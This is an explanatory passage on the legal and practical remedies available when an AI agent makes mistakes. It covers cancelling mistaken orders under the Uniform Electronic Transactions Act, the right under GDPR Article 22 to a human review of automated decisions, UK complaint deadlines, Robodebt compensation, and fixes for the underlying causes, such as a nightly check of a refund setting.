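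### Cancelling an order placed by mistake

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act sets the conditions for undoing a mistaken order placed with an AI agent. Suppose a café owner ordering from a wholesaler's AI agent types 500 chairs instead of 50. She can get out of the contract if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also promptly tell the wholesaler that she didn't intend the order, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the chairs, and not have used or benefited from them.

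The wholesaler can avoid the rule by having its agent repeat the order and ask her to confirm it. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* bars the wholesaler from excluding the rule in its contract terms.

The rule protects only individuals who make a mistake, so it doesn't help the wholesaler if its agent quotes $2 a chair.

Trading partners can protect themselves better by agreeing that both will run a security procedure that detects errors. If one skips it, the other can cancel a wrong order that the check would have caught. For example, two companies whose agents trade with each other could agree that each agent will compare every price with a shared list. The Act's official commentary applies this part of section 10 to machine errors as well as human ones.

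In the EU and Britain, consumers who buy online can often cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so they seldom need to prove an error, but sellers have no matching right to cancel.

### Asking for a person to look again

A decision can be harder to reverse than a payment if only the agent that made it can reconsider it. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies may not make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people solely by automated means, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law permits it or the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene. The company normally has a month to respond.

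Refusing a loan or closing a bank account is usually significant enough to qualify, but refusing a $60 refund probably isn't. The rule still applies if a person merely clicks "approve". In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had shut drivers out of their accounts by automated decision, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The rule can also apply to the company that supplies the assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held the same year that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

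Britain loosened its version of the EU's limits on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more such decisions but keeps the right to human intervention. Under both EU and British rules, the reviewer may still reach the same answer as the software.

Complaint rules cover smaller sums. A British financial firm normally has eight weeks to send its final response to a complaint, or fifteen business days if the complaint is about a payment. After that, the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A complaint is any expression of dissatisfaction about the service that alleges loss, material distress or material inconvenience, so a message to an AI support agent can count. If the agent records the conversation as resolved, the firm may not notice the complaint and may miss the deadline.

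### Paying for the harm and fixing the cause

A late refund doesn't cover every loss. One of the shop's 600 customers may have bought a more expensive replacement, and another may have paid overdraft fees. Australia's Robodebt welfare program gives an idea of how long repair can take, although its software did a simple calculation and was not an AI agent. From 2015 it worked out people's supposed debts by averaging their yearly income, which was unlawful. In 2020 the government agreed to repay more than A$700 million. Those affected also sued for compensation, and the government agreed to pay A$112 million and then, in 2025, a further A$475 million.

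Companies sometimes avoid apologizing for fear that a court will treat the apology as an admission of fault. In England and Wales, a 2006 statute provides that an apology or an offer of redress is not in itself an admission of negligence. In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops a claimant from using a later repair, such as the withdrawal of a faulty update, to prove negligence. The claimant can still use the repair to prove control if the defendant disputes it. In the Aesthetify case, a German court applying German law used the company's changes to its chatbot in the same way.

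A repair should fix the cause of a mistake, not just the latest wrong answer. Press reports linked an Amazon outage in December 2025 to the company's AI coding tool. Amazon pointed instead to misconfigured access controls, a fault it did not treat as specific to AI, and made a colleague's review mandatory before anyone gets access to live systems.

The shop can correct the setting by changing fourteen back to thirty, but another typing error would be just as likely. It could run a short program every night to compare the agent's settings with the published returns policy and alert the manager to any difference. The vendor could build the same check into its product for every deployer, or require a second person to confirm any change to a refund rule.
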